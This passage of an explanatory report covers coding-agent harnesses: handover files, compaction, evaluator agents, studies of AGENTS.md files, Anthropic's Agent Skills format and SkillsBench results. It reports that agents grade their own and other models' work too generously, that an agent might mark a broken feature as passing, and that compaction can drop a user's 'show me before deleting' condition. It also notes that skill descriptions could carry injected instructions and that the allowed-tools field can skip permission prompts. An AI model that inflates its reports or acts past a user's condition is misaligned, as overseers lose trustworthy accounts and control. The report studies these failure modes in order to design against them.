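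In the later sessions, according to *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a website that summarises the post, the agent reads the progress file and the Git history, chooses one feature and builds it. It tests the feature in a browser, commits the code and updates the "passes" field, but may not change anything else in the list. The list is in JSON, a strict data format, because agents are less likely to make stray edits to JSON than to an ordinary text document. The agents seem to be trusted to follow the rule against other changes, since the format would hardly matter if code locked the other fields.

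These files contain much of what a good engineer would leave for a colleague, and people can read and correct them. But they depend on the agent recording its work accurately in each session. If an agent marks a broken feature as passing, the agent in the next session has little reason to test it again.

### How compaction can lose an instruction

Starting a fresh session is one way to deal with a full context window. Compaction is the other, and most harnesses can do it automatically. It works in four steps:

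1. The harness measures the conversation in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, and waits until the total reaches a set limit. For their experiments on instruction files, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, set the limit for one harness, Qwen Code, at 60% of a window of 256,000 tokens.
2. The harness asks a model to summarise the conversation so far.
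3. It removes the older messages from the context and puts the summary in their place.
4. It calls the model again, and the agent continues from the summary.

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove duplicates from a customer database and adds, "Show me the list before you delete anything." The agent spends two hours finding duplicates, and the context window fills up. The summary records the goal, the tables the agent has searched and the 400 duplicates it has found. It leaves out the request to see the list, which hasn't affected any of the work so far. On the next call, the model receives a goal and 400 records to delete but no instruction to wait, so it could delete them without disobeying anything in its context.

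The model that writes the summary has to guess which details later steps will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes this as the basic weakness of compaction, because the decision about what to keep is irreversible. A prohibition is especially easy to lose because it may be irrelevant for hours before it applies. The next compaction works from the shortened conversation, so it can't restore an instruction that the first one dropped.

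A fresh session can also lose the instruction if nobody writes it into the handover files. A line in CLAUDE.md protects against both kinds of loss, and a hook is better still.

Another remedy is to keep the original conversation outside the context window. Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents, stores a complete log this way, and the agent can retrieve any part of it. *Building an internal agent*, a developer's account of a company's own agent, describes a similar arrangement, in which the agent can look up context it may have lost. The agent can recover what it lost only if it searches, and it may have no reason to search for a condition that its summary doesn't mention.

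### A separate agent to judge the work

With the progress files, the builder still judged its own features. In a second post, from March 2026, Anthropic reports that agents asked to assess their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a person can see that it's mediocre. The problem is worst in areas such as visual design, where no test can determine whether the work is good.

Prithvi Rajasekaran, who wrote the post, therefore divided the work among three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full description of the product. It leaves out most technical details, because an early mistake in them would affect everything that followed. A generator then builds the product one feature at a time, and an evaluator judges each feature.

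Before the generator writes code for a feature, it and the evaluator agree in a shared file on what will count as finished. For the level editor in a video-game maker, they agreed on 27 criteria. Once the generator has built the feature, the evaluator opens the running program in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. It scores the work on functionality, visual design, code quality and product depth. If any score falls below a fixed threshold, the feature fails and the generator receives a list of faults to repair.

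Using a second agent didn't solve the problem by itself, because the evaluator is also a language model and tends to grade other models' work generously. In early runs it found real faults, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgements he disagreed with and rewrote its prompt. The grading became acceptable after several rounds of this. He still argues for separate agents because making a separate critic sceptical is much easier than making a builder critical of its own work.

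Rajasekaran tested the arrangement by asking for a program for making retro video games, once with a single agent and once with all three. According to *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, an outside summary, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full harness took six hours and cost $200. In the single agent's version, the characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the controls. The full harness produced a game that he could play, although he got stuck behind a wall too high to jump.

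The difference is striking, but it comes from one request, and the harness's designer judged both results. The harness also had more than 20 times the budget. Rajasekaran doesn't report what a single agent would have produced with $200, or with the planner's description but no evaluator, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the evaluator contributed. The logs are better evidence of its contribution, because they record specific faults it found for the generator to fix.

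OpenAI's team also had agents other than the one that did the work review it. Codex first reviews its own changes, then asks other agents to review them, and keeps revising until they all approve. Lopopolo doesn't report how often those reviewers approve bad code, which is an important omission given Rajasekaran's experience with untuned evaluators.

### Parts that newer models made unnecessary

Anthropic has also removed parts of its harnesses. Its engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 started wrapping up its work early as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window, which they call "context anxiety". Compaction didn't stop this, so the earlier harness cleared the context completely and started a fresh agent with a handover file. The behavior disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic said the resets had become "dead weight". Rajasekaran ran his agents in one continuous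 session and relied on compaction.

With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran could then stop dividing the work into separate features. He also moved the evaluator from the end of each feature to the end of the build. When he asked for a music production program, the generator worked coherently for more than two hours without dividing the work this way. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124.

The evaluator still found serious gaps. The button for recording sound switched on and off but recorded nothing, and users couldn't move clips along the timeline. Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth using only when the model can't do a task reliably alone. He kept the planner too, because without it the generator built a simpler product.

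His first attempt to simplify the harness had failed. He cut many parts at once, got worse results and couldn't tell which parts had mattered, so he started again and removed one at a time. That method is sensible, but he doesn't publish scores for the different versions, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 while he was making the changes. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a simpler harness from that of a better model.

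An instruction that corrected one model's mistake may likewise be useless to the next model, which still has to read it. Hashimoto's method, as he describes it, adds a rule after each mistake but has no step for removing old ones.

### Whether instruction files help

More than 60,000 public repositories contain an instruction file such as AGENTS.md. OpenAI and Anthropic both recommend these files, and Codex and Claude Code each have a command that writes one. Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich and LogicStar.ai tested whether the files improve results.

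The researchers compared how agents performed with no instruction file, with a file generated by the agent's own recommended command, and with the file the project's developers had written. They used four combinations of harness and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with the smaller GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a Qwen model. Each agent had to fix a bug or add a feature, and it succeeded if its code passed a set of tests.

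The first group of tasks was SWE-bench Lite, 300 problems from popular projects that had no instruction files. The researchers built the second group from 138 past changes to 12 less famous projects whose developers had written such files. Many of these changes had poor descriptions and no tests, so an AI agent wrote new descriptions and tests, which the researchers checked by hand.

| Instruction file | Tasks | Average change in success | Average change in cost |
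|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | +20% |
| Generated | 12 less famous projects | −2% | +23% |
| Written by developers | 12 less famous projects | +2.4% | about +19% |

None of the three changes in success is statistically significant, so they could all be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain the higher cost of the generated files. Developer-written files added between about 6% (with GPT-5.1 mini) and about 42% (with GPT-5.2) to the cost.

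Developer-written files did significantly better than generated ones (p = 0.038), but the result is fragile. The researchers made four such comparisons, and a standard correction for multiple tests would remove the statistical significance. They put the gap at 7% in their introduction, while the averages in the table suggest 4% to 5%. Developer-written files helped three of the four agents a little but didn't help Claude Code.

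The agents did use the files. They ran uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With a file present, they also ran more tests and read more of the code. The researchers mainly attribute the higher cost to this extra work, which didn't noticeably increase the number of correct solutions.

The least useful part of the files was the repository overview, which most generated files contain. Agents that had an overview didn't reach the relevant code in fewer steps. GPT-5.1 mini took longer because it kept searching for the instruction file and rereading it, even though the text was already in its context. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers not to use generated files for now, and to write down only requirements an agent won't find elsewhere in the project.

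A smaller experiment also found no improvement in success. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three Python projects. Some runs had no guidance, some had the full AGENTS.md in every prompt, and in others the agent could look up a set of documents on demand. Claude Code solved 53% of its tasks without guidance and 56% with either kind of guidance. Codex solved 59% without guidance, 57% with the full file and 53% with the documents.

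Khatri's experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. By his own calculation, it had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point improvement. His examination of the failures is more informative. In one task, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure instead. Ordinary project notes wouldn't have corrected this design mistake.

One of Khatri's results suggests what a good instruction can do. The AGENTS.md of a project called opshin warns that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt. With the file in its prompt, it did so 2.4 times, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. The evidence comes from only a handful of tasks, and Khatri found the pattern after the fact, but it makes sense because the agent could otherwise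 have learned that the tests were slow only by spending time running them.

The evidence on efficiency is mixed. According to Khatri, an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues found that AGENTS.md files made agents work faster and produce less text, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs. Khatri suggests the studies may disagree because one used Codex and the other used Claude, and a task that is hard for one agent may be easy for the other. That can't be the whole explanation, because only one of the four agents Gloaguen and colleagues tested was Claude Code.

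These experiments count against the advice to generate an instruction file automatically, and they don't support the idea that a general description of a repository makes an agent more successful. They are weaker evidence against what Hashimoto and OpenAI's team do. Hashimoto writes down specific corrections, which is close to what Gloaguen and colleagues recommend. OpenAI's short file points to decisions and plans that an agent couldn't work out from the code, unlike a typical overview, which lists folders the agent could find with a quick search.

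The experiments were also narrower than the companies' claims. In every task, an agent started from scratch on a single repair or feature and succeeded if its code passed the tests. Code that passes can still break the project's conventions, and the harm may appear only after hundreds of further changes. Testing whether instruction files prevent that harm would require running the same long project with and without them, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports having done so.

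## How Anthropic's Agent Skills format works

OpenAI's team set up progressive disclosure by hand, with a short AGENTS.md that linked to longer documents. Anthropic's Agent Skills build it into a standard format. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* recommends creating a skill when part of CLAUDE.md has grown from a fact into a procedure.

### From a Claude feature to a shared standard

Anthropic introduced skills on 16 October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), they came out of work on Claude Code, which handled general office work well but often lacked the procedural knowledge that business tasks need. A few people had found skills before the announcement. In *16 posts tagged “skills”* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison describes asking Claude on 10 October to zip up a folder in its working environment. The folder held instructions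 and dozens of Python scripts for handling Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.

Other companies could copy the idea easily, because any agent that can read files can use a skill folder. Within weeks, developers had written loaders for Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches enterprise Agent Skills and opens the standard* reports that in December the developer Elias Judin found skill folders in OpenAI's products with the same file names, metadata and layout as Anthropic's. Anthropic published the format as an open standard on 18 December. OpenAI added skills to the Codex documentation within two days and to its developer API by 11 February 2026.

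By July 2026, Aider and Mini-SWE-Agent were the only harnesses in the study by Barbaste and colleagues that didn't support skills. On 22 October, Anthropic gave the Agent Skills standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anthropic counted more than 70 platforms that support skills, a million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. These totals are Anthropic's own and don't measure how many of the skills are good.

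Cornelißen (2026), in *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation*, notes that the specification still had no version number when Agent Skills moved to the Linux Foundation. Anthropic has proposed numbered releases so that harness makers can state which version they support.

### Inside the PDF skill

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) uses the PDF skill as its main example. Claude already understood PDFs well but had trouble changing them, for instance by filling in a form. The skill's folder contains:

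- `SKILL.md`, the main instructions
- `forms.md`, the instructions for filling in forms
- `reference.md`, more detailed reference material
- Python scripts, including one that reads a PDF and extracts its form fields.

SKILL.md begins with metadata in YAML, a simple format of labels and values. For a PDF skill it could look like this:

```yaml
---
name: pdf-forms
description: Reads, merges and fills in PDF files. Use when
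  the user mentions a PDF or wants help with a form.
---
```

Anthropic's *Agent Skills* limits a skill's name to 64 characters, which must be lowercase letters, numbers or hyphens, and its description to 1,024 characters. The description should cover what the skill does and when to use it. Neither field may contain XML tags. Anthropic's *The Complete Guide to Building Skills for Claude* explains that both fields go into the system prompt, where a malicious author could use them to inject instructions.

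The body of SKILL.md follows the metadata and can contain whatever the author likes, in ordinary text with headings. In the simplified PDF skill that Anthropic uses for teaching, the body has a few lines of code for extracting text and a link to the guide on forms.

### One request, stage by stage

Suppose a user uploads a tax form and asks Claude to fill it in.

1. **Startup.** The harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt. The context then contains the system prompt and the user's request, but no skill's full instructions.
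2. **Instructions.** Claude sees that the PDF skill fits the request and runs a Bash command to read SKILL.md. The body enters the context.
3. **Extra files.** The task involves a form, so Claude reads `forms.md` as well. The other file, `reference.md`, stays on the disk and uses no context.
4. **Scripts.** Claude runs the script that extracts the form fields. The list of fields enters the context, but the script's code and the PDF don't.

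If the user had asked only for a summary of the document, Claude would have had no reason to open `forms.md`.

The harness controls only the startup stage, when it withholds the full instructions. After that, the model chooses what to read and could open every file in the folder. OpenAI tries to prevent this in Codex with a prompt, quoted by Willison, instructing the model to read only as much of SKILL.md as the work requires, open only the reference files it needs, and run existing scripts instead of retyping their code. This is guidance, so the saving in context depends partly on the model following it.

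Anything the model has loaded stays in the context for later turns. Anthropic advises authors to keep the body short because every line adds tokens to each later call.

### What a library of 50 skills costs

Anthropic has published two sets of typical sizes for a skill. Its documentation gives about 100 tokens for the name and description and up to 5,000 for the body. *Building agents with Skills* (2026) gives about 50 and 500. The table shows how many tokens 50 skills would use under each set.

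| What the context contains | Larger sizes | Smaller sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 descriptions | 5,000 tokens | 2,500 tokens |
| 50 descriptions and one body | 10,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
| 50 descriptions and 50 bodies | 255,000 tokens | 27,500 tokens |

With the larger sizes, loading everything at the start would overfill a 200,000-token window, while loading one skill on demand would use 5% of it. With the smaller sizes, loading everything would be possible but wasteful, taking about 14% of the window. Progressive disclosure is therefore useful for a library of short skills and essential for a library of long ones. Supporting files widen the difference between the two approaches, since adding one 2,000-token reference file to each skill would increase the total for loading everything by another 100,000 tokens.

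The list of descriptions also grows with the library, so harnesses limit its size. *The 2% Ceiling* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex limits the list to 2% of the context window. It converts this to 5,440 characters for a window of 272,000 tokens, but 2% of that window is 5,440 tokens, and Barbaste and colleagues also describe the limit as a token budget. Fifty descriptions of 100 tokens each would just fit.

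The limit in Claude Code is less clear. An unofficial guide, claude.nagdy.me, puts the default at about 1% of the context window, or 2,000 tokens out of 200,000, which is too little even for 50 short descriptions. One user, Crosley, reports in *The Skills My Agent Could Not See* that Claude Code dropped none of his descriptions when they totaled 9,885 characters (roughly 2,500 tokens) and five when they totaled 21,848, which suggests the limit is higher. An agent can't choose a skill whose description it never receives, so some skills in a large library may be unavailable to it.

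### Four ways a skill steers an agent

A skill can steer an agent through its description, instructions, scripts and metadata, but the harness enforces only a small part of this.

The **description** influences whether the agent uses a skill. Anthropic gives "Helps with projects" as an example of a description that is too vague. A good one names particular tasks and words a user is likely to type, such as "sprint" or "create tickets" for a project-planning skill. The author should add detail if the agent overlooks the skill, and state when not to use it if the agent keeps loading it for unrelated requests. Anthropic suggests testing a skill on 10 to 20 relevant requests and aiming for it to load on 90% of them, though it calls this target aspirational. The model decides whether to load a skill unless the user types the skill's name as a command, which makes Claude Code load it directly.

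The **instructions** set an order of work. For example, a debugging skill by the programmer Jesse Vincent has the agent trace an error to its origin and fix it there, instead of where it appeared. A skill for releasing a website might list three steps: run the tests, build the site, and push it to the server. The model can still push before running the tests, so a team that can't accept this needs a hook that blocks the push until the tests have passed.

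The **scripts** replace the model's judgement with fixed code. Anthropic's staff noticed that Claude kept writing the same program to apply the company's colours to slides, so they had Claude save the program in a skill. The saved script treats every presentation the same way, whereas a program Claude writes from scratch may differ from the last one. But Claude still decides whether to run the script and can write its own version instead.

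Claude Code can take this decision away from the model. An author can mark a command in SKILL.md so that the harness runs it before the model sees the skill. In one of Anthropic's examples, a skill for summarising code changes contains the marked command `git diff HEAD`, which lists all changes since the last commit. Claude Code runs the command and replaces it with its output. The model therefore receives the actual changes even if it would otherwise have guessed at them, but the harness doesn't control what the model writes about them.

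The **metadata** can change what the agent may do, and the harness acts on it directly. The most important field is `allowed-tools`. SkillsMP, a directory of skills, summarises it as a list of pre-approved tools, though the name suggests a restriction. In Claude Code, according to the unofficial reference *Claude Skills*, the agent can use these tools without permission prompts while the skill is active. One of the specification's examples includes `Bash(git:*)`, which covers every Git command. In a session with manual approval, a skill with that entry could let the agent run `git push` without asking, so this field is worth reading before installing a skill from a stranger.

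Other fields do restrict the agent. If the author sets `disable-model-invocation` to `true`, only the user can start the skill. The *Frontmatter Cheatsheet*, another unofficial guide, adds that Claude Code then leaves the skill's description out of the context. Anthropic recommends the setting for tasks whose timing the user should control, such as releasing a website. It has also restricted some of its own skills. For example, Claude could once start the bundled code-review skill on its own, but now it has to wait for the user's command.

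### Skills that appear only under certain conditions

A harness can also check whether a skill is relevant before offering it to the model. In Claude Code, an author can use the `paths` field to tie a skill to a pattern of file names, and the skill becomes active when the model reads or changes a matching file. Claude Code can also use the skill's location. If a project keeps skills for its website in `packages/frontend/.claude/skills/`, Claude Code doesn't load them until the model reads or edits a file in `packages/frontend`. OpenHands has a similar trigger.

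OpenClaw, a harness that connects agents to messaging services, lets a skill's author list the programs, settings and operating system the skill needs. If the computer lacks any of them, OpenClaw leaves the skill out. Barbaste and colleagues give the example of kubectl, a program for managing groups of servers. On a machine without kubectl, instructions for using it would only clutter the context.

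These checks reduce the number of skills the model has to choose from, but they don't make it follow the ones it gets.

### The same skill in different harnesses

Willison (2025) called the new specification "deliciously tiny" but "quite heavily under-specified". Its small size made skills easy to adopt but left many details for each harness's developers to decide.

The nine harnesses that support skills differ more in how they load them than in how they find them. Six look in a shared location, `.agents/skills/`, and OpenCode also searches Claude Code's folders, so it can use skills installed for Claude Code unchanged. Pi has no special tool for skills, so its model opens SKILL.md like any other file. Gemini CLI asks the user to confirm before it activates a skill. Codex can install the MCP servers that a skill depends on. OpenClaw is the only one that doesn't use progressive disclosure.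 It loads the full instructions of every eligible skill at the start, so a large OpenClaw library would have costs close to those in the last row of the table.

Harnesses also differ in how strictly they read the metadata. The standard requires a name and a description, but Claude Code treats both as optional and uses the folder's name and the first paragraph of the text if they are missing. An author who tests a skill only in Claude Code may therefore unknowingly publish one that breaks the standard.

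A skill can lose restrictions when it moves from one harness to another. The *Frontmatter Reference*, an unofficial tutorial, lists a dozen fields that Claude Code added to the standard and says that other tools silently ignore them, though Barbaste and colleagues found that Pi supports one of them, `disable-model-invocation`. A harness that ignores this field would let the model start a website release that the skill's author had reserved for people. The tutorial calls the loss of these fields graceful, which is fair for a menu hint but not for a safeguard like this one.

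Anthropic's own products differ in what they allow a skill's scripts to do. In Claude Code, scripts have the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. Through Anthropic's API, they run in a container with no network access and can't install software. A skill that downloads exchange rates would therefore work in Claude Code but fail through the API. Skill authors can describe requirements such as network access in the `compatibility` field.

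### Skills and MCP

Anthropic compares MCP, which connects an agent to outside tools, to a professional kitchen, and skills to recipes. Sentry, a company that records errors in running software, offers an MCP server and a skill. The server gives an agent access to the error records, and the skill contains instructions for using them to find and fix bugs in a pull request.

Barbaste and colleagues conclude that skills have overtaken MCP, since nine harnesses in their study support skills and eight support MCP. The difference comes from adding Pi to the sample. In April, six of the study's eight harnesses supported skills and six supported MCP, and those totals didn't change. The researchers later added Hermes, OpenCode and Pi, which all support skills. Hermes and OpenCode also support MCP, but Pi rejects it.

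Pi's developers recommend writing a command-line program with a short manual, which an agent can use through Bash without a special protocol. A skill can serve as the manual. This works well for a program that converts files, but less well for a service that requires a login. In a comment that Willison quotes, Sean Lynch argues that MCP's real advantage is keeping the login process out of the agent's context, and possibly out of the harness. An agent can't leak a password it never receives, but a skill alone doesn't keep the password from the agent.

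### Whether skills are more than prompts in files

Will Larson was sceptical when Anthropic introduced skills. In *Building an internal agent*, he recalls wondering, "can we just use prompts and tools?" He changed his mind after his engineering team at Imprint added skills to its agent.

Imprint uses the agent for many workflows, each with its own prompt. Once there were dozens, the prompts became hard to manage. The same advice had to appear in many of them, so nobody could improve all the workflows at once. The prompts also contained irrelevant material that could confuse the agent. For example, some of the agent's tools needed ordinary Markdown, while others needed the slightly different formatting language that the messaging service Slack uses.

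Larson's team searched the existing prompts for repeated advice, moved it into skills and deleted the duplicates. The harness now puts the list of skills into the system prompt, and the agent calls a tool to load a full skill. Each workflow can require, allow or prohibit particular skills, which changes the list the agent receives. Larson suspects that requiring a skill is usually a mistake and that the agent should choose.

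Every Slack message the agent sends has to include a link to the prompt behind it. The agent had always added the link but formatted it in several different ways. Larson reports that with a skill the format is "(almost always) consistent", and the people who write workflows no longer have to think about it. Another skill contains examples of right and wrong ways to handle large files, which he says nobody would have added to each prompt. He now wishes he had adopted skills much earlier.

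This is one engineer's account, without measurements, but it bears directly on the sceptic's question. Imprint's version doesn't support scripts or extra files, so its skills are just prompts in files. The improvements Larson describes must have come from keeping each piece of advice in one place and loading it when it was relevant. The sceptic is right that such a skill gives the model only text, but organising the text this way still solved a real problem.

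Anthropic's PDF skill also includes working programs, which is why Willison calls skills "more than just prompts". Larson wants to add a sandbox so that his skills can run Python too, mainly because code does arithmetic more reliably than a language model.

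## Whether skills improve results, tested by SkillsBench

Larson's account of skills at Imprint included no measurements. In February 2026, Li, Chen and colleagues published *SkillsBench*, a set of test tasks for measuring whether skills improve agents' work. They had agents attempt the same tasks with and without skills and compared how many the agents solved. They later published a larger revision with newer models.

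### The same tasks with and without skills

The revision has 87 tasks in eight domains, including finance, natural science, office work and software engineering. Li and colleagues estimate that a specialist working without AI would need one to four hours for each of 53 tasks and more than four hours for each of another 28.

Each task has a written instruction, a set of files in an isolated container, one or more skills, and a program that checks the result. No language model takes part in the scoring. A run succeeds only if it passes every check. In one run, an agent correctly worked out an earthquake's location, strength and time but got its distance from the edge of the tectonic plate wrong, so the run failed.

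The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and harness. Fifteen used OpenHands, and the other three used Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Each combination attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs.

A skill that contained the answer to its task would make this comparison worthless, so Li and colleagues don't allow a skill to name the task's files, include the task's numbers, list the exact commands that solve it or mention its tests. The skill has to describe a method for a class of tasks. The task's instruction may not tell the agent which skill to use. An AI agent checks every submission for leaks before human reviewers look at it. The reviewers accepted 87 of 400 submitted tasks.

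### The average gain

Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. All 18 combinations improved. The smallest gain was 4.1 points, for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and the largest was 25.7 points, for GLM 5.1, both in OpenHands. The February edition reported an average gain of 16.2 points across 84 tasks and seven combinations, although one of its diagrams showed 12.66.

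Gains in points are hard to compare between strong and weak agents, because an agent that already solves most tasks has little room to improve. Li and colleagues therefore also report the normalised gain, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 46.8% of tasks without skills and 66.5% with them:

(66.5 − 46.8) / (100 − 46.8) = 19.7 / 53.2 = 37%

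Skills cut this agent's failures by 37%, compared with an average of 25.5% across all the combinations. This measure can mislead on its own, since a rise from 90% to 95% and a rise from 10% to 55% both give a normalised gain of 50%.

Skills can partly make up for a weaker model. MiniMax M2.7 solved 34.9% of tasks with skills, slightly more than GLM 5.1 solved without them (32.7%). But GPT-5.5 in OpenHands solved 51.5% without skills, the best result without them and more than eight of the other combinations of model and harness solved with them.

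### Where the gain comes from

The gains were very uneven across tasks. The ten tasks that improved most gained 67 points on average and account for nearly half of the total improvement. The other 77 gained about 10 points each, which is still useful.

One of the ten tasks asks the agent to use river flow records to find places at risk of flooding. Without the skill, agents improvised their statistics, for example by choosing a simple cut-off, and only 1 of 54 runs succeeded. The skill specified the method that the US Geological Survey uses, the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, and the program functions that apply it. With the skill, 37 of 54 runs succeeded, so the models could evidently do the calculation once they were told which one to use.

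With skills, success rates rose 28.8 points on natural science tasks and 11.6 points on software engineering tasks. About half of the software engineering gain comes from one task on caching for language models, where success rose from 1.9% to 94.4%. The other 15 tasks gained only about 6 points on average. These small gains fit the weak results for AGENTS.md files in the study by Gloaguen and colleagues. Models already know a lot about programming, and an agent can learn about a project by reading its code, but it can't find an unfamiliar scientific method that way.

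The choice of tasks also makes the average gain higher than most users should expect. Contributors had to submit tasks that were "significantly easier with Skills", and reviewers ran agents with and without the skills before accepting them. That is sensible for studying how skills work, but it means the 16.6-point gain isn't an estimate of what a skill adds to an ordinary task. The skills were also unusually good. Li and colleagues scored them for qualities such as clarity and completeness, and they averaged 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills generally.

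Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) go further in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*. They argue that contributors tailored the skills so closely to the tasks that each task's skills together amount to a step-by-step solution. In their example, a task about flooding days at river stations, one skill explains how to download the water levels, another gives the web address of the flood thresholds, and a third contains code for counting the days. *Skill Coverage* (2026) describes the skills more favourably, as reusable material from public repositories, marketplaces and partner companies.

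Both descriptions are partly true. The three flooding skills would help with many rivers and dates, so they aren't an answer key. But Li and colleagues examined the ten most improved tasks and found that several of the skills included the exact file format or mathematical property that the scoring program checks. An agent in ordinary use will rarely have a skill that fits its task so well.

Skills also add text to the context, so some of the gain could in principle come from more text of any kind. SkillsBench has no control condition that adds the same amount of irrelevant text, and Li and colleagues list this as a limitation.

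### The same model in different harnesses

Three models ran in both OpenHands and their own company's harness, so comparing their results shows how much a skill's benefit depends on the harness.

| Model | Harness | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points | Runs that used a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 | 74.3% |
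| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 | 54.0% |

Opus 4.7 did about equally well in Claude Code and OpenHands without skills, but scored 8 points higher in Claude Code when both had them. All three models gained more from skills in their own company's harness, though GPT-5.5 still had its best score in OpenHands.

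For Gemini, part of the reason may be that the agent often ignored the skills in OpenHands. It solved 68.7% of the tasks in runs where it used a skill and about 34% in the rest, almost the same as its success rate without skills. But the agent may have used skills mostly on tasks where they were likely to help, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

That explanation doesn't fit Opus 4.7, which used skills slightly more often in OpenHands but benefited less from them. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent may acknowledge a skill and then work without using it, or that a skill loaded early may lose its influence during a long run. *Skill Coverage* also points out that an agent can pass a task after using only part of a skill.

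The differences between harnesses are also uncertain. Each success rate comes from 261 runs, so its margin of error is about 6 points either way, and the margin on a difference between two gains is larger. None of the three differences would be convincing by itself, although all three are in the same direction.

### Skills that agents wrote for themselves

Li and colleagues tested whether models can write their own skills, which would remove the need for people to curate them. They used Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A "creator" agent received the task and Anthropic's skill for writing skills, but not the curated skills, and had to write a skill without solving the task. A "solver" agent then started afresh and attempted the task with the new skill.

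| Harness and model | No skills | Skills written by the agent | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with their own skills than with none. Claude Code did worse even though its runs with its own skills used a higher reasoning setting than its runs without skills.

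The researchers read a dozen of the solvers' records to find out why, and identified several problems:

- **Unused skills.** Ten of twelve Codex and Gemini records contained no sign that the solver had found the new skill.
- **Lost time.** In Claude Code, the creator and the solver shared one run. In a task about converting a 3D model, the creator produced a correct file while preparing its skill, but followed the instruction not to solve the task and left the file in a temporary folder. The run ended before the solver had produced anything.
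- **Confident mistakes.** For a task about calculating the mass of a scanned object, one skill stated that the measurements were in millimetres and converted them. The solver trusted it and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand.

These problems explain less than they seem to. An unread skill can't mislead the solver, so Codex and Gemini should have scored about the same as they did without skills. Instead they lost more than 11 points. The mass example is also doubtful, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the scoring program to accept answers in millimetres too. The researchers chose records with extreme results, so the problems may be less common in other records.

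One self-written skill did much better than the curated one on a task to repair a web page whose contents jumped around. But its creator had worked in the same container and listed the exact faulty components and the identifiers that the scoring program checks. The benchmark forbids this kind of answer key in curated skills.

The February edition used a simpler method, in which the agent wrote down useful procedures before starting the task. Results fell by only 1.3 points on average across five combinations, and Opus 4.6 improved by 1.4. In *SoK*, a survey of agent skills, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the February decline to incorrect or overly specific advice. The later records suggest that bad advice is only one of several causes.

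Both editions support the conclusion that a skill a model writes before it has solved the task is a poor substitute for a curated one. Neither edition tests systems that write skills after seeing which attempts worked.

### Long skills and harmful skills

Li and colleagues found that tasks with short or medium-length skills improved far more than those with the longest ones.

| Length of the skill text | Tasks | Gain in points |
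|---|---|---|
| Compact | 22 | 19.0 |
| Standard | 22 | 21.5 |
| Detailed | 38 | 14.5 |
| Comprehensive | 5 | 0.7 |

The number of skills showed a similar pattern. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points and those with two or three gained 19.0, but those with four or more gained only 10.1. The researchers conclude that skills should give focused instructions and leave out whatever the agent can work out for itself.

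This advice is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Only five tasks have the longest skills, and the groups contain different tasks, so we can't tell whether the length of the skill or the task itself made the difference. A complicated task may need a long skill and still be hard even with one.

Skills made 13 of the 87 tasks worse, compared with 16 of 84 in February. Li and colleagues describe three ways this happens, based on the records. A skill may recommend an elaborate method when a simple one would do, replace a better approach the model would have chosen on its own, or lead the agent to use software it can't debug. They propose that each skill should state its expected cost, the situations it doesn't suit and a simpler method to fall back on.

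The harm was small, however. The largest declines were 7.4 percentage points, in a task about scheduling exams and another involving Suricata, a program that monitors network traffic. Each task had 54 runs with skills and 54 without, so a 7.4-point decline means four fewer successes. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, but the rise from one success to 37 in the flood-risk task could not. SkillsBench therefore gives much stronger evidence that a good skill can help than that a well-made skill can do harm.

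### What happens when a skill gets shorter

A better way to test the effect of length is to shorten a skill and give the agent the same task. Xu and Wu did this with 40 SkillsBench tasks in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (July 2026). They focused mainly on cost, since developers often shorten skills to save money.

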